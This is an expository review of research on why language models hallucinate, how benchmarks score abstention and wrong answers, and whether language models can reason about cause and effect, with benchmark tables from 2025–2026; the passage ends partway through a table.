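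The bounds also have little to do with documents in the prompt. If a model summarises a contract, a program can in principle compare the summary with the contract and reject anything that does not match. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model would have to invent anything in that case.

For the wider argument, the most important exception is a model that declines to answer. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. The theorem still holds for it because the model is badly miscalibrated. It gives all its probability to a reply that is uncommon in real text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound falls to about zero. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful program that would also never hallucinate. It has a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and it says "I don't know" to everything else.

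OpenAI therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala had already warned against reading their theorem as proof that hallucinations are inevitable. Post-training makes models less calibrated. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the pretrained version was well calibrated and the post-trained version was less so.

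### Tests with controlled data

Outsiders can rarely count how often a fact appears in a commercial model's training data. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) avoided this problem by building their own training data from film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They trained very simple models that predict each item from the one before it, and varied how often records were repeated to control the share that a model saw exactly once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the models' output rose from about 0 to about 50%, in roughly a straight line. A perfectly calibrated model should have reached nearly 100%, but these models became less calibrated as more records appeared only once, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the expected rate of false records.

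Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies and tried to reduce hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating them. In one run with T5, an older design, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training. This made the model overconfident about those biographies, so it spent less of its output on facts it had barely learned, and its hallucination rate fell by about 40%. With two versions of GPT-2, which is built more like today's chatbots, late repetition made hallucination worse, and early repetition reduced it by only 8 to 10%. The experiments are good evidence for the link between hallucination and facts seen once, but much weaker evidence about how to train a large model.

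Some miscalibration may reduce hallucination, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that no amount of it can eliminate hallucination within Kalai and Vempala's framework unless the model only makes statements found in its training data. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements that its training data do not contain. If unseen statements outnumber true facts by 10,000 to one, then with 99% probability at least 99% of what the model innovates is false. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated, and adding training data does not change it as long as the model keeps innovating.

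The proof assumes that, as far as the training data reveal, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for what strangers ate for lunch, but false for arithmetic and any other subject in which known facts bear on unknown ones. A model that has learned to add can correctly answer a sum that appears nowhere in its training data. The proof therefore doesn't establish the parrot critique, even though it seems to leave a model only two options, repeating and inventing.

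Das and Srivastava acknowledge that their framework has no notion of truth beyond what the source of the training data contains. They suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucination without stopping the model from producing new statements. Their experiment doesn't add much. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and counted an output as a hallucination if a judge thought it could not be a review, which doesn't test whether the output is true.

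### Why models still guess after post-training

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, and developers have used it to reduce hallucination considerably. Kalai and colleagues think much of the remaining hallucination persists because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, and a model that abstains has none. Abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, however unsure the model is.

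"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade answers on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest three or four points for an answer that does not help the user, which could well include "I don't know", and five or six for a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

A test of two OpenAI models shows how this affects a ranking. Kalai and colleagues gave both models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions unchanged, then added a note that only right answers would earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

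| Model | Instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. Its lower accuracy on the plain questions came from abstaining rather than from a lack of knowledge.

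Search supplies many facts that a model lacks, but it does not remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing, a guess still scores at least as well as answering "I don't know."

This argument is plausible but much less secure than the theorem. Kalai and colleagues show that the tests reward guessing, but they do not measure how much of the guessing in current models comes from developers pursuing those scores. OpenAI itself concedes that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations". It also released GPT-5-mini even though the model abstained on most of these questions and scored lower on accuracy than an older model, so a low score does not always stop a developer from releasing a model. Three of the four authors did this work at OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the problem being fixable.

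### When to answer and when to abstain

The remedy they propose is an old one from school exams, which is to take marks off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

The expected score for answering is greater than zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Below that threshold, abstaining has the higher expected score. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 3/4, so a model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points by answering and 0 by abstaining.

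| Penalty L | Answer only if more than this sure | Expected score at 60% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | abstain |

In the contract example, the model gave "six" years a probability of 0.80. If that probability accurately reflects how likely the answer is to be right, the model should answer when the penalty is 3 and abstain when it is 9.

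No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, because a made-up weight limit for a lift could do much more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each test question to state its own penalty, which they call an open rubric. A good model would then guess freely when the penalty is low and hold back when it is high, as students do when they know how an exam is marked.

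In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. In the questions, they expressed each penalty as partial credit for abstaining, which leads to the same choices. They mainly wanted to see whether the scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they do not.

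With the usual scoring and no stated penalty, the safeguard made all four models look worse. It cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to about 14%, but it also cut the right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty level, including zero, where the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

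The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still answered too often. With one point off for each mistake, GPT-5 averaged 0.18 when the question stated the penalty and 0.05 when it did not. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a model that never answered would have scored higher. At a penalty of 3, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%, but a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right.

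The researchers used default settings and did not aim to rank the four models, and short factual questions are a narrow test. They also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they question a chatbot. A lawyer could easily add one to a prompt, but these results suggest that in early 2026 doing so would have helped a little and the lawyer would still have received too many confident mistakes.

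### Consequences for the parrot critique

A theorem supports the critics' expectation that models invent things where their training text is thin, at least for pretrained models. It is more specific than the critique because it concerns individual facts. A heavily documented subject can still contain thousands of facts that only one document states, such as a side effect in a single case report or a decision in the minutes of a town meeting. A model can be excellent on the subject in general and unreliable on those facts, even if its training data contains no errors.

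The same theorem makes no assumption about understanding, so it doesn't support the claim that the model fails because it doesn't understand. Kalai and Vempala remark that even an ideal, superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately. A person who had to complete "Adam Kalai was born on" and could not answer "I don't know" would do no better than DeepSeek-V3 did.

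The bound does not apply to a model that abstains at the right moments, so the mathematics does not support the view that hallucination is inherent in language models either. But a model that abstains still does not supply the fact. GPT-5-mini left 63% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered, and a professional who needed those answers would have had to find them elsewhere. A missing answer is usually a smaller problem than a wrong date that looks like a right one, because the professional can see that it is missing.

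## How often current models invent facts

If models invent facts mainly on subjects their training text rarely covers, they should be more accurate about facts that more documents mention. Two research groups tested this in 2022.

### Obscure facts in 2022

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took quiz questions and counted the training documents relevant to each one. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right with around ten such documents and more than 55% with around 10,000. The counts are rough, because only a third of the documents in a sample of 300 contained enough information to answer the question.

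Kandpal and colleagues also looked at people's answers, to check whether questions about obscure things are harder in general. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers then trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions that had few. Extending the trend, the researchers estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-3, to do well on rare facts from memory.

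In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) wrote 14,000 questions about facts such as film directors and birthplaces, and measured each subject's obscurity by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 most obscure questions, a model with 20 billion parameters got 16% right and the much larger GPT-3 got 19%. Larger models did better mainly on well-known subjects. Even some of the right answers may have been guesses, since a person's name often hints at their nationality.

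### A test that counts abstentions

Both groups counted only right answers, so a false answer and an "I don't know" looked the same in their results. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, separates the two. Its test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A program drafted the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The questions include how many million British thermal units of heat a short ton of coal coke gives, to one decimal place (the answer is 24.8), and which 2020 Privy Council case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law.

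The model gets no documents and no tools. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A second model then grades each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted, and the company computes a net score:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, which puts the threshold for answering at 50%.

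Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. In November 2025, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 81% of the other 61%. Its hallucination rate was therefore 81%, but it gave wrong answers to 49% of all the questions. A low rate does not show that a model knows much. The lowest rate on the original questions was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must have declined nearly everything it could not answer.

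Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. It answered slightly fewer questions correctly than GPT-5 but gave far fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it by answering more questions correctly, although Gemini's hallucination rate was 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

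### Results in late 2026

By October 2026, the best net score on the original questions had risen from 4.8 to 44, set by GPT-6 Astra. Much of the improvement came from greater knowledge. In September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, the highest share Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured. But it attempted 93.4% of them despite the instruction to abstain when unsure, and about a quarter of its answers were wrong.

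Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, answered 65.4% of questions correctly. The published rates imply that wrong answers rose from about 22.0% of all questions with Fable 5 to about 23.8% with the newer model. Right answers rose by the same amount, so the two models had the same net score.

In October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the test with a new version of 3,000 questions. It dropped questions that had been published or that nearly every model could answer, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version. The table gives results from both versions. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published accuracies, hallucination rates and net scores, and a row may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

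| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | original | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | original | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | original | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | new | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | new | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

The last two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and the models' ranking depends on the column. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model listed there, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. Leaving aside partly right answers, about one in four of Fable's answers was wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Carbon's. But Carbon left more than a third of the questions without a full answer.

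Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If wrong answers lose no points, Fable scores 68 and Carbon 59. Their scores are equal when a wrong answer loses about half as many points as a right one gains. If it loses three times as many, Fable would score about 2 and Carbon about 45, assuming that neither model changed which questions it answered. Someone brainstorming names of suppliers to call might reasonably choose Fable, but someone copying drug doses into a chart should prefer Carbon and still check every dose.

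The Gemini results are also relevant to whether hallucination is a fixed property of language models. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% in late 2025. Less than a year later, the rate was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These figures come from different versions of the test, but the change in questions is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's higher overall ranking partly to fewer hallucinations.

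Developers have more reason to pursue such gains now that Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5% in its overall index of model ability. Under those weights, Carbon earns about two points more than Fable.

Neither luck nor memorising published test questions can explain scores like these. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' results on published and private questions, the models scored an average of 0.2 points higher on the private ones.

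Newer models have since improved in accuracy again. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the new version, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Accuracy alone doesn't show how often either model guesses wrongly.

### When the model can search

All these figures are for models answering from memory. Many professionals use a model that can search, and search helps most where memory is weakest. In 2022 Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the top Wikipedia paragraph that a search program found for each question. GPT-3's share of right answers rose from about 34% to 41%. The paragraph corrected a wrong answer on 17% of the questions and spoiled a right answer on 10%. The harm came mostly from bad search results, since only 14% of the paragraphs that spoiled an answer contained the correct answer.

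The published breakdown implies that GPT-3 got about one question in six wrong even when the retrieved paragraph contained the answer. Current models read far better than GPT-3, so that proportion is out of date, but finding the right source still doesn't guarantee that a model will use it correctly.

Google DeepMind's FACTS tests (2025) have four parts: answering from memory, answering with search, keeping to a supplied document, and answering questions about images. Google's own Gemini 3 Pro ranked first among 15 models, with an overall score of 68.8%. Its error rate was 35% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's when answering from memory and 55% lower when answering with search. The overall score does not distinguish false answers from missing ones.

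*AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎* ("Has the AI Hallucination Problem Really Been Solved?"), a 2026 opinion piece in Chinese by 張, gives a much less favourable figure. In a February 2026 study it cites, the best model had an average hallucination rate of 30.2% with web search switched on. The piece does not name the study or explain what the 30.2% is a share of, so the number is weak evidence about search in general. It also quotes error rates of 0.7 to 1.9% for top models on certain other tests. Both sets of figures can be correct, because the rate depends on how hard the questions are and what the testers count as an error.

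How well a model searches depends partly on what it already knows. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model needs to understand a question's context and acronyms to search for the right thing. It also needs to recognise when to search, and a model that guesses confidently may never look anything up. They suggest that a small model such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got only 16% of their questions right but often declined to answer the rest, may suit work with tools, because software can pass the questions it declines to a search program.

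Things can still go wrong when the right law is in the prompt, as the earlier contract example shows. Suppose a solicitor asks how long a client has to sue over an ordinary contract, and a search finds the Limitation Act 1980.

- The model might misread the Act and apply the twelve years for deeds.
- It might correctly answer six years but cite the section on deeds, which is a false attribution.
- It might combine the six-year limit with the rule that fraud can delay the start of the period, and conclude that the client still has time, although nothing in the file suggests fraud. Each rule is real, but no source supports the conclusion.

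A test that checks only for the answer "six years" would catch the first error but miss the second. The solicitor would find the third hardest to notice, because every citation would lead to a real rule.

### How far the rates carry over to professional work

The AA-Omniscience questions are deliberately hard, so a model that gets 22% of them wrong will not necessarily get 22% of everyday questions wrong. Jackson and colleagues caution against applying their groupings of models to questions of a different difficulty. They also found that models from three companies led in the six fields, so a hospital and a law firm might reasonably choose different models.

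Professional work rarely consists of one short question with one known answer. A memo might contain twenty factual statements. If each independently had a 95% chance of being right, the memo would be free of errors only about 36% of the time. Many of the questions that matter most to a client, such as whether to settle a claim, have no answer that a program could mark.

Artificial Analysis asks each question once, so its test doesn't show how consistently a model answers. Net scores for a sample of models hardly changed over ten runs, but a model's score can stay steady even if individual answers switch between right and wrong from one run to the next. Google DeepMind's new Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model, from a rival company, scored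 92.4%.

The tests also provide little evidence of how models handle recent changes. Fewer than 2% of the original AA-Omniscience questions concerned information first made public in 2025, the year of the test. A tax adviser, however, may need this year's rates more than any others.

Obscurity on the web is only a rough guide to what is rare in a profession. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that page views may not reflect how often people write about a subject. Few Wikipedia readers look up the limitation period for deeds, but legal textbooks often state it, so a model may know it well. A client's emails and an unpublished side agreement may decide a case without appearing in any training data. A model can use them only if someone puts them in the prompt or gives it access to the files.

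## Whether language models can reason about cause and effect

A model can have every relevant fact in its prompt and still draw the wrong conclusion about what caused what. People make this mistake too. In 1986 British doctors published results for two kidney stone treatments, open surgery (A) and removal through a small puncture (B):

| | Successes with A | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
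| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment B has the better record overall, but A did better with both small and large stones. Doctors mostly used A for large stones, which are harder to treat, so B looks good partly because it went to patients with easier cases. Stone size is a confounder because it influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

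A fairer comparison estimates how each treatment would have done with all 700 patients, of whom 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones:

- A: 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83%
- B: 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% = 78%

Adjusting for kidney stone size reverses the ranking of the two treatments. If a language model only recombines text and has no model of the world, it should do badly on causal problems like this one unless the answer was in its training data.

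### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to turn causal inference into mathematics, sorts causal questions into three levels:

1. Association is about what goes with what. Among patients who had treatment B, how many recovered? The answer is 83%.
2. Intervention is about what would happen if someone acted. If doctors gave B to every patient, how many would recover? After adjusting for stone size, the answer is 78%.
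3. A counterfactual is about what would have happened otherwise. One patient had B and it failed. Would A have cured her?

Pearl writes the first quantity as P(recovery | B) and the second as P(recovery | do(B)). The "do" means somebody sets the treatment, overriding whatever would normally have decided it. Counterfactuals are harder still, because nobody can treat the same patient twice under the same conditions.

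The table doesn't show that one should adjust for stone size. The same numbers could have come from a study that grouped patients by low and high blood pressure a week after the operation, instead of by small and large stones. The treatment might then affect blood pressure and, through it, recovery. If nothing else had influenced the doctors' choice of treatment, the overall comparison would be the right one and B would be the better treatment. To tell the two cases apart, one has to know from outside the data that a stone has its size before the doctor picks a treatment. Adjusting for size is also enough only if there is no other, unrecorded confounder, such as the patients' general health.

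Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version of this point, called the causal hierarchy theorem. Observations alone are generally not enough to determine what an intervention would do. One also needs an experiment, such as a randomized trial, or assumptions about what causes what.

### The "causal parrots" argument

A language model only observes text in pretraining, so the theorem seems to imply that it can't learn about causes, however large it is. Yet models often answer causal questions correctly. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is possible because the text may state the causal assumptions that the theorem requires.

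Their example is that air gets colder with altitude. A scientist could infer this from measurements in many towns, but a reader can learn it from one sentence in an encyclopedia. A language model trains on that sentence as one more observation, which makes "yes" a likely continuation of text that asks whether altitude affects temperature. Text therefore contains correlations between causal facts, and a model can learn these without inferring causes from evidence.

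A second example shows what a written statement about causes can add to data. Countries that eat more chocolate per person have more Nobel laureates, with a correlation of 0.79, probably because wealth increases both. Zečević and colleagues simplify this to three coin tosses. The first determines whether a country is rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if the second coin lands heads, and has many laureates if the third does, while a poor country has neither. Half of the chocolate-eating countries then have many laureates. But if someone forced a country chosen at random to eat a lot of chocolate, its chance of having many laureates would stay at one in four. Data on chocolate and laureates alone can't reveal this, but anyone who has read that wealth causes both can work it out.

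Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is only because its training data contained the fact. They tested only how well models answer, and they concede that they cannot prove the conjecture, since they would have to trace each answer to its source in the training data.

Some of the questions that Zečević and colleagues asked language models were about causal chains, such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" GPT-3 answered 45% of these correctly, and all of them once the prompt included a few worked examples. Luminous and OPT also improved with examples, but with some prompts they did so by giving the same answer to every question. Always answering "yes" scores 75% on this test. GPT-4 got every chain right without examples, but the researchers suspected that its training data included an earlier version of their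 paper.

One of their results fits the conjecture poorly. GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. It probably did so by applying a general rule about chains of causes, which it may well have learned from text, rather than by reciting facts about these things. A definition of parroting that includes learning a rule from text and applying it to new cases would also include much of what students do.

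### Learning from other people's experiments

A model doesn't intervene in anything during pretraining, but much of its training text describes interventions. Doctors write up randomised trials, and programmers post that a crash stopped after they changed a certain line. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn from such reports how to run new experiments of its own, as a person might learn to be a scientist from a textbook.

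Lampinen and colleagues built small artificial systems of five variables, A to E, with different causal links each time. An expert program first changed each variable in turn to find out what that variable affected. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used what it had learned to choose the best action. The researchers trained a transformer only to imitate records of the expert's actions. In these records, D never affected E.

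They then let the trained agent act in new systems where D was the main influence on E. It ran the experiments, discovered the link and exploited it, with nearly the best possible results. Its choices matched the expert's strategy more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, including two based on correlations. In another experiment, it correctly tested groups of variables that it had never seen the expert test together. The agent needed to act at test time, not just observe.

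This is a strong reply to the claim that passive training rules out causal learning. The agent learned a method for finding causes, and a method can work on causes that don't appear in the training data. But the agent had unlimited flawless demonstrations in tiny systems, whereas the web has reports of varying quality about a very complicated world. The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model with no post-training. It could apply an experimental strategy to new cases when its prompt contained examples with explanations and reasoning.

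### What an adaptable agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that copes well when its surroundings change must have learned a causal model.

Performance is measured by regret, the gap between the agent's average result and the best possible one. The changes are interventions on the variables in the agent's environment, or random mixtures of such interventions. If the agent makes the best decision under every change, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct which variables affect which, and how strongly. If it makes slightly worse decisions, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small regret, its error grows in proportion to the regret. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced ones in which a variable has no effect on the average result.

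An invented example shows how one can read a cause off an agent's decisions. An agent bets on whether a machine will fail today, and wins the same amount for a correct bet either way. The machine fails on 20% of days. Engineers now announce that they will force a valve shut with probability p and otherwise leave the machine alone. As they raise p, the agent keeps betting that the machine will run until p reaches 0.6, and then it switches. A perfect bettor switches when the overall chance of failure is exactly 50%. If q is the chance of failure with the valve forced shut, then

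0.6 × q + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5

so q is 0.7. An outsider who has only watched the bets now knows what shutting the valve does. Richens and Everitt's proof repeats this kind of step, with different mixtures, until it has recovered the whole causal model.

The theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the outcome they concern, which includes diagnosing a disease but not prescribing a drug. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes two later results. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem to some sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. Richens and several colleagues showed that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned approximately how its environment responds to its actions.

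None of these theorems shows that a language model has a causal model. They apply only to agents that adapt well to a very large set of changes, and whether language models do so is an empirical question. The theorems do rule out the view that an agent could adapt to all these changes by correlation alone. Critics and defenders should therefore be able to agree to test whether a model still gives the right answer when the system it is asked about changes.

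### Tests with written questions

Early tests gave conflicting results. In 2023 Kıcıman and colleagues found that OpenAI's models beat earlier methods on questions about what would have happened if events had gone differently. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) points out that these questions were simple. Each typically gave one event and asked what would have followed if it hadn't occurred.

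The survey also describes a 2023 evaluation in which GPT models often claimed a causal link between two events that had none. This weakness may come from the training text, since people often write that one thing led to another but rarely write that two events were unrelated.

Zhijing Jin and colleagues designed a test called Corr2Cause that excludes everyday knowledge. Each question states which of several lettered variables correlate and which become independent once another is held fixed. The model must then judge whether a causal claim follows. Seventeen language models did little better than guessing. GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both false positives and false negatives, according to *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026). Models fine-tuned on such questions did very well, but their scores fell sharply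 when the variables were renamed.

Jin and colleagues also built CLadder, the best-known test of formal causal inference. Each computer-generated question describes in words which variables affect which, gives some probabilities, and asks something at one of Pearl's three levels, such as whether a treatment would raise the chance of recovery. The answer is always yes or no, so guessing scores about 50%. GPT-4 scored 62% in the original study. By 2026, GPT-5.5 could score about 95% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

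In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) show that such scores are much weaker evidence of causal reasoning than they seem. They trained a random forest, a simple program that combines the votes of many decision trees, on features such as the length of the question, the presence of certain phrases and whether the first probability is larger than the second. The program answered 87% of CLadder questions correctly, although it did no causal reasoning.

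It could do this because the question generator leaves patterns. When a question asks about the average effect of a treatment, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the wording is "increase" or "decrease" nearly always gives the answer. These questions therefore can't show whether a model knows when to adjust for a confounder. In the kidney stone data, which does require that adjustment, comparing the two overall success rates would lead to the wrong treatment. In another type of question, the answer depends only on whether the wording is "affect" or "not affect".

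Clarke and colleagues then deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background and the description of what affects what should make many questions unanswerable, but it lowered the scores of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing some or all of the probabilities should have forced the models to guess, but they still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one case, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when "hard" was deleted from "hard-working". CLadder has been public since 2023, and Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have probably learned its patterns from copies in their training data.

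The deletions are better evidence about the test than about the models. A person who knew causal inference could also guess the missing description from a story about smoking and cancer, and would score above chance without the numbers. Clarke and colleagues didn't give the shortened questions to people, so nobody knows how much a competent reasoner's score would drop.

Their detailed results also contain evidence on the other side:

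| Type of CLadder question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, answering at once | GPT-5.5, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a treatment | 97% | 96% | 99.6% |
| Effect on those who had the treatment | 99% | 82% | 89% |
| Choosing what to adjust for | 62% | 82% | 92% |
| Counterfactuals in systems without chance | 49% | 70% | 94% |
| All questions | 87% | 81% | 95% |

On counterfactual questions about deterministic systems, the random forest does no better than random guessing, so the surface features it used can't explain why GPT-5.5 gets 94% right. Writing out the steps adds 24 points on these questions. The model had the same training data with and without written steps, so any memory of CLadder is unlikely to account for the whole gain. Subtler patterns might still help the model, and only 74 questions were about choosing what to adjust for.

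Clarke and colleagues also tested models on CounterBench, a newer set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Every commercial model they tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48.6% and 52.2% with or without reasoning, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79%. The researchers prompted the models for one-word answers. Scores this close to chance across several generations of models are odd, and the prompt or the questions may partly explain them.

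### Familiar names and longer texts

Clarke and colleagues deleted the information and kept the familiar names. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) instead replaced names such as "smoking" and "cancer" in CLadder questions with X₁ and X₂. They left the numbers and causal links alone, so the right answer stayed the same. On questions about interventions, the average score of five small open models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, which is close to guessing. Nine larger open models lost 6.7 points on average. The loss was 21 points for stories about vaccines, 12 for stories about smoking, and almost zero for stories that already used made-up words.

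These models were evidently relying on what they already knew about vaccines and smoking. But they had to answer without writing out any steps, and GPT-5.5's results on CLadder show how much those steps can matter. Yu and Zhou report larger losses on two tests of common sense, where they replaced every noun in the question. Those losses are less informative, because a reader can hardly apply common sense without knowing what the question is about.

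Professionals mostly learn about causes from documents, and *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can reason about causes in text. It asked three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 short passages: what caused an event, what a new action would lead to, and what would have happened if something had been different. GPT-5 got 93% of the first kind right, 82% of the second and 72% of the third, and Gemini 3 Pro scored within a point of GPT-5 on each. Harder passages can't explain the decline, because all three questions concern the same passage. But the second and third kinds of question may have been lower in quality, since Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted them together with their answers, although human annotators checked and edited them.

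In a hospital or law firm, a model that can identify the cause of an injury from a report may thus be less reliable at judging whether an earlier scan would have prevented it. Negligence cases often depend on whether earlier action would have prevented the harm.

### Finding and repairing a hidden cause

All these tests give the model the evidence and the question, but someone investigating a real failure has to decide what to look at first. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simulated production systems, such as a greenhouse, data centre or hospital ward, whose output has dropped for a hidden reason.

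In one greenhouse, the irrigation runs about 12 times a day, but the best rate is about 26. This disturbs the plants' nutrition and damages the leaves. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause, and three other controls reduce the yield if turned up too far. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield, but only because both depend on when the crop was planted. Correcting the irrigation raises the weekly yield of a typical unit from about 690 grams per square metre to about 1,040.

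The agent gets a report that lists about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. It can run 15 experiments. In each one, it can either measure 400 units as they currently run or set any combination of controls on 400 fresh units. It can also write code to analyse the results. Between turns it sees only the latest result and its own notes. At the end it recommends a repair and explains the cause.

The simulator applies the recommended repair and scores it:

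score = (output after the repair − output with no repair) ÷ (output after the best repair − output with no repair)

A repair passes at 0.9, which in the greenhouse means a yield of about 690 + 0.9 × 350 = 1,005 grams. The explanation passes separately if the agent mostly identifies the signal that tracks the hidden cause, the misleading correlations, and the direction in which each effective control works. Chen and colleagues accept an answer only if both the repair and the explanation pass.

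Of 12 models, GPT-6 Astra did best, with accepted answers in 43% of the 54 systems. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models were below 4%. The figures for the top three models are averages of three runs, and single runs vary a lot. Sol's three results were 43%, 22% and 31%.

More of the repairs worked than these figures suggest, because agents often found a repair that they could not explain. The share of working repairs depended heavily on the kind of problem:

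| What made the problem hard | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confounder makes the wrong thing look like the cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| The records leave out some units, which distorts the correlations | 58% | 56% | 50% |
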